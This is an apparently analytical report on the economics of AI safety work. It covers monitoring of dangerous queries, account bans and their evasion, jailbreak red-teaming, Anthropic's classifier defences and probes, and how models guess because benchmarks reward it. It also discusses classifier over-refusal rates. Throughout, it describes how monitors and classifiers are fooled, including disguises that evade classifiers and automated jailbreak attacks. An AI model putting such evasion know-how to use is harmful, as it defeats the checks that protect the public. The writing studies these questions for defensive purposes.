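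In the earlier example, monitors that flag only 5% of dangerous queries would almost always catch an attacker who needs 100 answers, because the chance that all 100 queries go unflagged is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The false alarms would also be manageable. If the monitors flagged 0.1% of harmless queries, as Greenblatt supposed, a million harmless queries would produce 1,000 false alarms, and an expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours. Because a flag sends the query to the expert instead of blocking it, harmless users would still get their answers, though they would lose some privacy.

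The result depends heavily on how many answers the attacker needs:

| Dangerous queries needed | Chance of catching the attacker if monitors flag 5% | Share monitors must flag for a 99.4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 5% | 99.4% |

Greenblatt thought an attacker was more likely to need hundreds or thousands of queries than a handful, but he isn't a biosecurity expert and acknowledged that the whole disagreement might depend on this number. If one or two good answers are enough, the monitors must be about as robust as the model he hoped to do without.

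The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 people tried separately, the chance that at least one got through would be about 70%. To limit this risk, Greenblatt proposed that the company close the service, or spend much more on review, once the FBI had more than three open investigations. If attackers came one at a time, the chance that any of the first four succeeded would be only about 2.3%. The rule would help less if many attackers worked at once.

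O'Gara replied that the plan still relied on automated monitors, and that attacks on such monitors often succeeded at least half the time. Greenblatt pointed out that the attackers in those experiments could keep adjusting their attempts, whereas under his plan an attacker's first sign of failure would be a ban. O'Gara agreed that bans would probably help a lot and that 2023 models could probably detect 5% of attacks, but worried that attacks using images might one day fool monitors more than 95% of the time. O'Gara also noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system.

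The calculation also treats each query as an independent chance to catch the attacker, but a method that fools the monitors once may fool them every time. Suppose half of all attackers have a method that the monitors never detect, and the monitors flag 10% of the other half's queries. The monitors still flag 5% of queries on average, but the company now catches only about half the attackers. Greenblatt wanted to reduce this risk with varied monitors, some of which would see only part of each exchange. He also accepted that more robust models would help considerably.

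Banning accounts doesn't stop an attacker who can open a new one after every ban. That attacker will lose about five accounts over 100 queries and then finish the project. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its model's abilities, with more than 16 million exchanges in total, or about 670 per account. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one network of resold accounts ran more than 20,000 at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The episode suggests that accounts are easy to get, though it didn't test the kind of monitor Greenblatt had in mind, because the companies weren't asking for weapons.

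Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, considers bans weak for this reason. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he suggested that customers might have to deposit $500 before using the latest model. A well-funded group could easily afford to lose five deposits, or $2,500. Greenblatt's passport check would be harder to get around, and an arrest would do more than a ban. Neither helps with models that anyone can download, because their users have no account to close.

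Even a company that catches a dangerous user may not report them. OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account eight months before that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities and decided not to, according to Fortune (2026), and the account's activity didn't meet the criteria for an imminent threat. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (paNOW, 2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after police released the attacker's name. Because OpenAI had detected the first account, it isn't clear that a more robust model would have changed the outcome, but better rules for reporting users and better ways to keep banned users out might have.

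### FAR.AI's change of emphasis

FAR.AI had a different reason for putting money elsewhere. Its 2023 *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* described adversarial robustness as a well-studied field that had made only modest progress. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transformed the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" meant that nobody could practically exploit an AI system to cause a catastrophe.

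The hope that robustness would be solved later rested partly on commercial incentives. Once much of the world economy ran on vulnerable AI systems, spending on robustness could rival all of today's spending on information security. A foundation that funded the work now might therefore be paying for something companies would eventually fund themselves.

FAR.AI preferred what it called fault-tolerant alignment. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and developers often use a second AI system to score the first one's behaviour. If the scorer has a weakness, training can teach the main system to exploit it. Developers using a fault-tolerant method assume that such weaknesses exist and try to limit the damage. They might use several independent checkers, so that one can still detect a problem when others fail. They might also return the main system to an earlier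 version and retrain it with a corrected scorer, which would only need to resist the exploit already found.

This argument was mainly about AI systems exploiting one another. It is a weaker reason to give up on preventing misuse, because a training process that tolerates a faulty scorer won't stop a terrorist from jailbreaking the finished product. FAR.AI still saw a case for some robustness research. Most earlier work had dealt with small changes to images, and FAR.AI thought realistic attacks on language models deserved more attention.

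FAR.AI now does much of that work itself. Its testers examine models for OpenAI before release and for governments afterwards, and have found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a minimum standard alongside *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, listing attacks that any leading model should withstand. The standard requires only defences that some developers already use, and FAR.AI says the remaining gaps can be closed without a scientific breakthrough.

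Gleave spent most of a decade doubting that anyone would solve adversarial robustness, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that he now thinks defenders can win against people seeking long, detailed help with something harmful. Someone building a weapon needs the model to cooperate for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, whereas someone attacking an image classifier needs only one wrong label. Experts can still break the best models in weeks, he said, and he is less hopeful about requests that have both good and bad uses. Davies has also seen the time some models can resist his team rise from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

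Even if Gleave is right that robustness is improving, research isn't necessarily the best use of a grant, because companies that lag behind mostly need engineers to build defences that their rivals already have. Outsiders could do more by making the gaps public and helping people report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. FAR.AI is paid to find such flaws, so it has some interest in this conclusion, but the uneven results across developers support it.

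### Work that companies would have done anyway

The Effective Altruism Forum post that compared safety effort to a thermostat also argues that some outside safety work achieves nothing or does slight harm. It assumes that a company spends money on safety until another dollar there would earn no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a foundation then pays for safety work the company was about to do, the company saves money, which it will probably spend on making its models more capable. If the foundation publishes the work, every company that uses it saves money.

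Fewer incidents mean less alarm, which could cancel out the benefit of even work that no company would have funded. The post therefore recommends political advocacy and research into how countries could verify a treaty. The author also sees value in ambitious alignment research that wouldn't affect today's incidents. Technology companies might respond to advocacy by lobbying harder, but the author expects this to cost them much more than it costs the advocates. The post doesn't estimate what a dollar of advocacy achieves, so its ranking is mostly a judgment about which work is neglected.

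The weakest premise is that companies would have done the work themselves. That is plausible for mistakes that embarrass them in front of customers. For jailbreaks that harm strangers, it conflicts with the main reasons for expecting companies to stop early, and by the post's own account, its model applies much less to work with little commercial value. The effect of outside help also depends on its form. In the earlier model of the stopping point, a firm that received $2 million of free protection would cut its own spending by $2 million, leaving the chance of a breach at 1.4%, but a discovery that halved the cost of protection would halve that chance.

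The concern about warnings doesn't depend on this premise, and visible harm clearly can create pressure. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. The New York Times (2026) reported that survivors had filed 30 lawsuits in about a week, on top of seven from victims' families in April. But these lawsuits concern the failure to call the police and may do little to make models harder to jailbreak. A foundation can also choose work that removes few warnings, such as better protection against a skilled biological attacker, which would leave most small incidents as common as before.

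*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* gives another reason to avoid problems that companies already understand. If leaders won't release a system while they can see that a problem is unsolved, solving it brings forward the release, along with any dangers they haven't noticed. Jailbreaks fit this argument badly because developers have known about them for years and kept releasing models, although the order that suspended Claude Fable 5 suggests governments may be less tolerant.

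### Whether stopping 99% of users is enough

*Is 99% Enough?*, a blog post by a security researcher, questions the adversarial-grade standard and argues that developers should put attacks out of reach of 99% of users and stop worrying much about the remaining 1%. A language model accepts an endless variety of inputs, so the researcher thinks nobody will ever prove one completely robust, and expects attackers to find a way around each new defence. Few users could carry out the mathematical searches behind some of the strongest attacks. The researcher would keep studying those attacks to learn how models work, but would put the practical effort into detecting successful attacks and responding quickly.

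Stopping most attacks is a sensible target when harm adds up in small amounts. If 100 fraudsters each try to steal $10,000, stopping 99% of them cuts the expected loss from $1 million to $10,000. Stopping 99.9% would save only another $9,000. But if 100 people each try to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Cutting each person's chance to 0.1% would reduce that to under 10%. In the Redwood Research plan, Greenblatt similarly thought that society might tolerate up to 100,000 queries from cybercriminals if the aim was to keep damage below $100 million, but that a few hundred from a bioterrorist could be too many.

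The 99% figure also describes the wrong group. People who want to build a weapon will try harder than ordinary users, and they can copy methods that others have worked out. FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that anyone could find the ingredients of some successful jailbreaks online in about fifteen minutes. A Cambridge study, mentioned in the notes to Gleave's interview, found that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, was teaching its cells to jailbreak models for help with explosives.

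*Is 99% Enough?* concedes that people perhaps shouldn't use a language model where no failure is acceptable, while noting that humans fall for tricks too. A hospital can follow that advice by keeping a chatbot away from its drug pumps, but a developer has a harder time because it doesn't choose what its customers try to do, and a chatbot that helps with homework may also know how to help with a weapon. The closest a developer can come is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model, as Greenblatt proposed for biology. That is much harder for hacking, because malicious code can look a lot like ordinary code, and Gleave says the companies earn their revenue from coding.

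## How far firms reduce hallucination and everyday error

Companies have the strongest commercial reasons to improve reliability when their own customers suffer from the mistakes and no attacker is involved. If firms stop well short of what high-stakes uses need even in this case, they will probably stop sooner when the victims are not their customers.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues traced hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

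In the second stage, the developer could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday therefore has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that admits ignorance has none. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

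The authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, and zero from "I don't know". Multiplying by 1 − t leaves p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so it should decline.

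Even a small penalty can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone o4-mini wins, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. Rescoring those results with penalties gives the following points per 100 questions:

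| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points reverses the ranking. With a penalty of one point or more, a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both models.

Models can adjust to a penalty for wrong answers when the prompt states it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring rule stated in each question. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough, and all four still scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points.

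### What caution costs

The same researchers had models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A company that looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the method. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty for errors.

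Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that people used to confident answers would soon leave a chatbot that admitted ignorance even 30% of the time. These users would also be the customers closest to leaving, whose preferences matter most when a firm decides how good to make its product. Xing added that measuring uncertainty takes more computation than guessing, because the model must consider several possible answers.

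The 30% figure is probably higher than most people would see. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of SimpleQA's questions, but those are deliberately obscure. If one in 20 of a customer's questions were that hard, and the model declined those at the same rate, it would say "I don't know" to about one question in 40.

The objection about computation is stronger for consumer products than for professional ones. The remedy Kalai and colleagues tested calls the model three times instead of once. If each call cost one cent (a hypothetical figure), a subscriber who asked ten questions a day would cost the company an extra $6 a month, a large part of a $20 subscription. A lawyer has more to lose from a false answer. In US cases where a court ordered payment over a lawyer's use of invented material, the median sum was $3,000, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Spending an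 extra two cents per question would be worthwhile if it prevented one such mistake in 150,000 questions.

OpenAI disputes the premise, arguing that a model needs much less computation to estimate how reliable its answers are than to make them accurate. A small model that hasn't learned Māori, for example, can reply that it can't answer a question in Māori. Training a model to recognise its limits could therefore take less computation than making it answer everything twice, though the poor scores at high penalties show that developers hadn't yet trained their models to do this well.

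### When professionals want guesses

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. Suppose a correct citation saves a lawyer $100 of research, and a false one that reaches the judge costs $3,000. The penalty is 30 times the reward, so the model should answer only if it is at least about 97% sure.

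If the lawyer always spends $10 looking the case up, a false citation wastes only that $10, and the threshold falls to 10%. A careful lawyer might prefer a model that guesses freely, because a doubtful lead is still worth checking. Professional demand for an accurate model should be strongest where checking an answer takes nearly as much work as producing it, as it may for a long engineering calculation or a summary of a thick medical file.

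Professionals in medicine, law and engineering need better final results than consumers do, but they can get them by hiring someone to check the model's work. That gives developers less reason to improve the model, so they may not reduce errors any further for professionals than for consumers.

### Error rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and loses nothing for declining. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, publishes a leaderboard with scores from −100 to 100. In the first results, only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a harder set of questions.

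The leaderboard also gives a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In May 2026 the blog Live in the Future listed rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it gave false answers to about 37% of all questions. By November the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is inexact because the questions changed, but that change can hardly explain such a large fall.

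Developers still balance accuracy and caution differently. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers and five wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68 right, but its score of 46 implies 22 wrong. A customer who loses nothing from a wrong answer is better off with Fable 5.1. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, Gemini 4 Carbon nets about 18 points per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 about −130. Fable 5.1 would do better if the customer could get it to decline more often by explaining the stakes.

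These results count against the strongest version of Xing's argument, that hallucinations would persist until business incentives changed. Google has a large consumer business, yet it has trained models that often decline to answer. Its chatbot may not decline as often with ordinary customers, because a company can give the same model different instructions in different products.

### Invented cases in court

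Court decisions are the best public record of AI errors in professional work. The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions involving material that AI invented, usually citations to cases that don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The database had 1,398 in early May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. It grew by about five decisions a day in both periods, so growth was no longer accelerating.

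People representing themselves account for most of the American cases, but Vaquill also counted 587 that involved lawyers. There were four in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

Some of these lawyers had paid for specialist tools. Only 117 of the 587 entries name the tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, one of these products, a US appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems. Those systems are now old, but their makers were already selling them to customers for whom errors could have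 serious consequences.

The lawyers caught submitting AI errors may not be typical of the customers who push developers hardest. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) looked at 114 American cases and found that 90% of the firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. A lawyer working alone has less time to check citations than a large firm and less power to demand a better product. But small practices dominate the American legal profession, so these figures don't prove that large firms make fewer mistakes per filing.

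The growing number of cases also does not prove that the tools are getting worse. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, and judges and opponents have become more alert to invented citations. And the cases lag behind the technology. In November 2026, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported $3,000 sanctions over a brief from the previous year.

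### Being right every time

A model can also fail at a task it usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variations.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model got credit for a family of questions only if it was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variations. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

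A model that gets four tries at each of the four questions in a family must answer correctly all 16 times to earn credit for that family. If it had an independent 3% chance of error on each try, it would do so only 61% of the time. The models' actual scores were higher, which suggests that errors are concentrated in particular families and that a model that fails once on a task is likely to fail on it again. Asking twice therefore catches fewer errors, because a model that repeats its mistake gives matching answers. Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

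The results don't measure how often people see such errors in ordinary use. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, and they chose questions where a failure would look absurd.

Ordinary accuracy scores can make large differences in reliability look small. Scores of 96% and 98% look almost the same on a leaderboard, but the first model fails twice as often. Suppose an insurer uses a model to read 100 numbers from photographs, and one mistake spoils the result. If the model reads each number with 97% accuracy and its errors are independent, it has less than a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. For a 99% chance, it would need 99.99% accuracy on each number.

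A test of this size couldn't confirm such accuracy. Even if a model answered 544 representative questions perfectly, the tester could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 180 tries. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 right answers in a row. Showing which product is reliable enough for customers with high stakes is therefore expensive, so they have trouble buying the reliability they need.

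### Whether demanding customers close the gap

Companies have begun to use stricter tests for AI sold to professionals. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of 120 legal tasks that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Under this rule, adding an unnecessary citation with a 10% chance of being false cuts the expected credit for otherwise perfect work by 10%. Developers are also paying attention to consistency. Google researchers created Humanity's First Exam, and the company launched a public competition on reliability alongside it (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*).

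There is much less evidence from medicine. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, only five of them empirical studies. They differed too much in methods and definitions for the reviewers to combine the results. So it is unclear whether hospitals, which have more at stake than most law firms, get more reliable systems than the public does.

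Demanding customers are probably narrowing the gap but not closing it. The fall in hallucination rates during 2026 suggests that commercial pressure reduces errors that customers notice and leaderboards measure. It should work less well on rare errors, which are expensive to measure, and on errors that customers can easily catch. An outside grant for general factual accuracy would therefore probably replace a good deal of money that companies would have spent anyway.

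Researchers could test this by checking every factual claim in a random sample of legal filings and medical notes written with AI, including ones nobody had challenged. Repeating this each year, with separate error counts for the model's draft and the version the professional signed, would show whether the models were improving or people were just catching more of their mistakes. If the drafts stopped improving while still containing errors that would be dangerous if missed, high-stakes customers would have reached their own stopping point, and anyone who skipped the checking would bear the remaining risk.

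## What each further step of jailbreak resistance costs

Customers gain little from jailbreak resistance, so how far a company takes it depends heavily on the cost. If the cost rises steeply once ordinary customers are satisfied, even a company that cares about people who aren't its customers may stop early, and a foundation's money will buy little extra resistance. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has described two generations of the same defence and reported each one's running cost, how many harmless requests it blocked and how well it resisted attacks.

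### How a classifier defence works

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They first wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. The rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model with no refusal training then wrote many sample questions and answers, both permitted and forbidden. Software translated and rephrased these samples and combined them with known jailbreaks, to cover more of what an attacker might try.

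The researchers used the samples to train two classifiers. One checks each request before the main model answers. The other scores the answer as the model writes each token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

The classifiers use computing power on every request, including the great majority that are harmless. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude's website, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so most of the text the classifiers check is what users send.

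Users would wait longer if the classifier scored only complete answers. Scoring each token as it appears avoids most of this delay, but some harmful text can reach the user before the classifier reacts. This happened 117 times in a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts.

Companies also pay for testers and staff. Anthropic paid outside red-teamers $95,000 in the first programme, and later raised its top reward from $15,000 to $35,000. Staff probably cost far more. The paper on the second generation has 29 authors, and if each had spent three months on it at $400,000 a year (an invented figure), their time would have cost $2.9 million. But a company pays for most of this work once, however many customers it has, while computation and false refusals increase with the number of requests.

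### From an unsellable prototype to a usable product

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours in total trying to jailbreak the first system Anthropic gave to red-teamers. They sought answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and nobody found a single jailbreak that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the system was so strict that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, and few customers would pay for it.

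Anthropic then built a version that was practical for customers. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The earlier system had survived red-teaming, but the red-teamers never attacked this version, which covered only chemical weapons.

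Applying the improved methods to the prototype's original subject matter gives a closer comparison. The resulting classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic, compared with the prototype's 44%, and stopped more of the attacks collected during the red-teaming. The new classifiers had an advantage, because the attackers had designed those attacks for the prototype and had no chance to adapt.

With refusal training alone, about 14% of the attacks sampled from the same collection succeeded against the prototype. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Each classifier reduced the remaining failures by at least a factor of four, which looks more like the cheaper of the two cost curves described earlier, where each halving of the risk costs about the same. Two added layers are too few to show whether a third or fourth would do as well.

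### The people a classifier blocks by mistake

The first usable version added about 0.4 percentage points to the false-refusal rate, which amounts to about 4,000 refusals a day on a million harmless requests. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.05% for the second generation, or 500 refusals a day. If every request comes from a different person, about 3,500 fewer people are wrongly refused each day, or almost 1.3 million a year.

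A developer can always reduce false refusals by raising the score at which the classifier blocks a request, but then it will miss more attacks. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests form two overlapping bell curves. For a basic classifier their centres are four standard deviations apart, and for a better one they are five apart. (Both figures are invented.) The developer then has these choices:

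| Harmless requests blocked per million | Harmful requests missed per 1,000, basic classifier | Harmful requests missed per 1,000, better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 239 | 44 |
| 4,000 | 89 | 9 |
| 50,000 | 9 | 0.4 |

Suppose the service also receives 1,000 harmful requests a day. If the basic classifier wrongly blocks 4,000 requests instead of 500, it catches another 150 harmful ones, with about 23 extra false refusals for each. If it wrongly blocks 50,000 instead of 4,000, it catches another 80, with 575 extra false refusals for each. This is the steep rise that pessimists about robustness have in mind. The better classifier avoids much of it. At 500 false refusals, it misses fewer attacks than the basic one misses at 4,000.

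A developer can move the threshold in either direction much more quickly than it can build a better classifier. Anthropic, for example, enlarged the safety margin on Claude Fable 5.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would notice the classifiers more often than someone planning a holiday.

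They first set limits on false refusals, such as an increase of no more than 0.5 percentage points on one collection of ordinary conversations. They then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The level of protection against attackers therefore depended on how many false refusals customers would tolerate.

### Cheaper checks in the second generation

One of the older classifiers read only the request and the other only the answer, so they could miss an answer that looks harmless on its own but dangerous alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaces the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request.

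Red-teamers had found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Against the exchange classifier, they found two in 226,000 attempts, less than half the rate. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the older pair, because the older system had used a smaller model to check answers.

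Most traffic is plainly harmless, so the researchers next added a small classifier that reads everything and passes only the most suspicious 10% or so to a larger one. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run, so the two together cost about 43% as much as running the larger one on all traffic. The small classifier can be allowed to raise many false alarms, because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the two-stage system needed less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computation and was about as hard to break.

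The production system replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that detects signs of dangerous content in the main model's internal calculations. The main model has to do those calculations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For one mid-sized open model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for even a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

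Google has had a similar experience. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks using far less compute than a language model would. But probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and the work of finding and fixing such weaknesses offsets some of the saving.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their four systems:

| System | Computation, compared with the older classifiers | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
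|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and fairly certain. If the older classifiers added about 24% to the computation needed to run the main model, as they did in 2025, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

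Progress on false refusals is smaller than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% implies, because the two figures come from different papers. In the later paper, the older classifiers refused only 0.073% of requests, so the production system's rate was about a third lower. The production system also refused slightly more requests than the two systems in between.

The robustness figures are the least certain because they are based on so few successful attacks. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the production system and found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If that system had been no stronger than the two-stage system, they would still have had a 48% chance of finding at most one. There is stronger evidence that the newer systems beat the older classifiers. Together, the newer systems had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older classifiers.

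These red-teamers were not the strongest possible attackers, either. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute reports that automated attacks have since beaten leading classifiers.

### Whether scale favours attack or defence

A drop in the computation needed for defence helps less if attacks also need less. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation attack and defence each take. They took language models of many sizes, up to about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained them on simple tasks such as recognising spam, then on examples of successful attacks.

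At every model size, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could keep the same success rate without doubling its own. If, for illustration, each doubling forced the attacker to use 50% more, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much computation as at the start, and the attacker only 58 times as much. However, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, very large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend.

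*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) is more encouraging for large developers. It measures how much computation a defender needs to reduce the success rate of an attack of fixed strength to 10%. That amount grew as N^0.60, where N is the size of the model, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. As a share of the computation originally used to train the model, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

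A large company could easily afford that, but a defence that lets through one attack in ten is hardly adversarial-grade. The result also depends on the training method, since models trained with another method did not reach the 10% target at any level of spending tested.

Attackers can also use AI to find jailbreaks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. More capable models were better attackers, but their success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A developer's newest model may therefore have some protection from automated attack without extra work, but only until attackers get an equally capable model. AISI's tests have shown that this protection isn't enough against skilled people.

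Extra training doesn't always increase the computation an attack needs, either. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that one small open model was hardest to jailbreak partway through its training. Two later stages roughly halved the computation that the most efficient attack needed to succeed half the time. In another model, extra training specifically for safety raised the computation needed for the most efficient attack by about 16%, but the success rate of a less efficient attack rose from 36% to 67%.

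Getting past classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of the kind that fool classifiers, Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce answer quality less, as AISI's testers did.

Even a modest loss of quality could matter in a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this by assuming that someone using an unprotected model gets each step of a scientific process right 95% of the time. With classifiers, their assumptions imply an average of 77%. The chance of completing 50 steps then falls from one in 13 to about one in 470,000. For a five-step process, it falls only from 77% to 27%. Real attackers can repeat a failed step, so the benefit is probably much smaller than in the 50-step example.

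### Moving along the cost curve and lowering it

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) formalizes the claim that robustness gets steadily more expensive. In its simplified contest between an attacker and a defender, each addition to the defender's budget helps no more than the previous one, and beyond some point it helps less. This is because a sensible defender protects the most dangerous areas first, so later spending goes to less dangerous ones.

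The proof assumes a fixed set of defences, so it describes what a company must give up to get more protection from those defences. Likewise, the owner of the basic classifier in the earlier example can catch more attacks only by refusing ever more customers. But a new method can reduce what the company gives up at every level of protection.

Anthropic's results mostly show better methods lowering the curve. Between the exchange classifier and the production system, computation fell about 43-fold with no sign that jailbreaks had become easier to find. The earlier drop in refusals from 44% to 1.74% also came largely from better methods, since loosening the prototype's thresholds would have let more attacks through. Over the range tested, better methods have more than offset the increases in computation and refusals that come with extra protection. The tests provide much less evidence about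 stopping experts with automated tools, where the curve could still be very steep.

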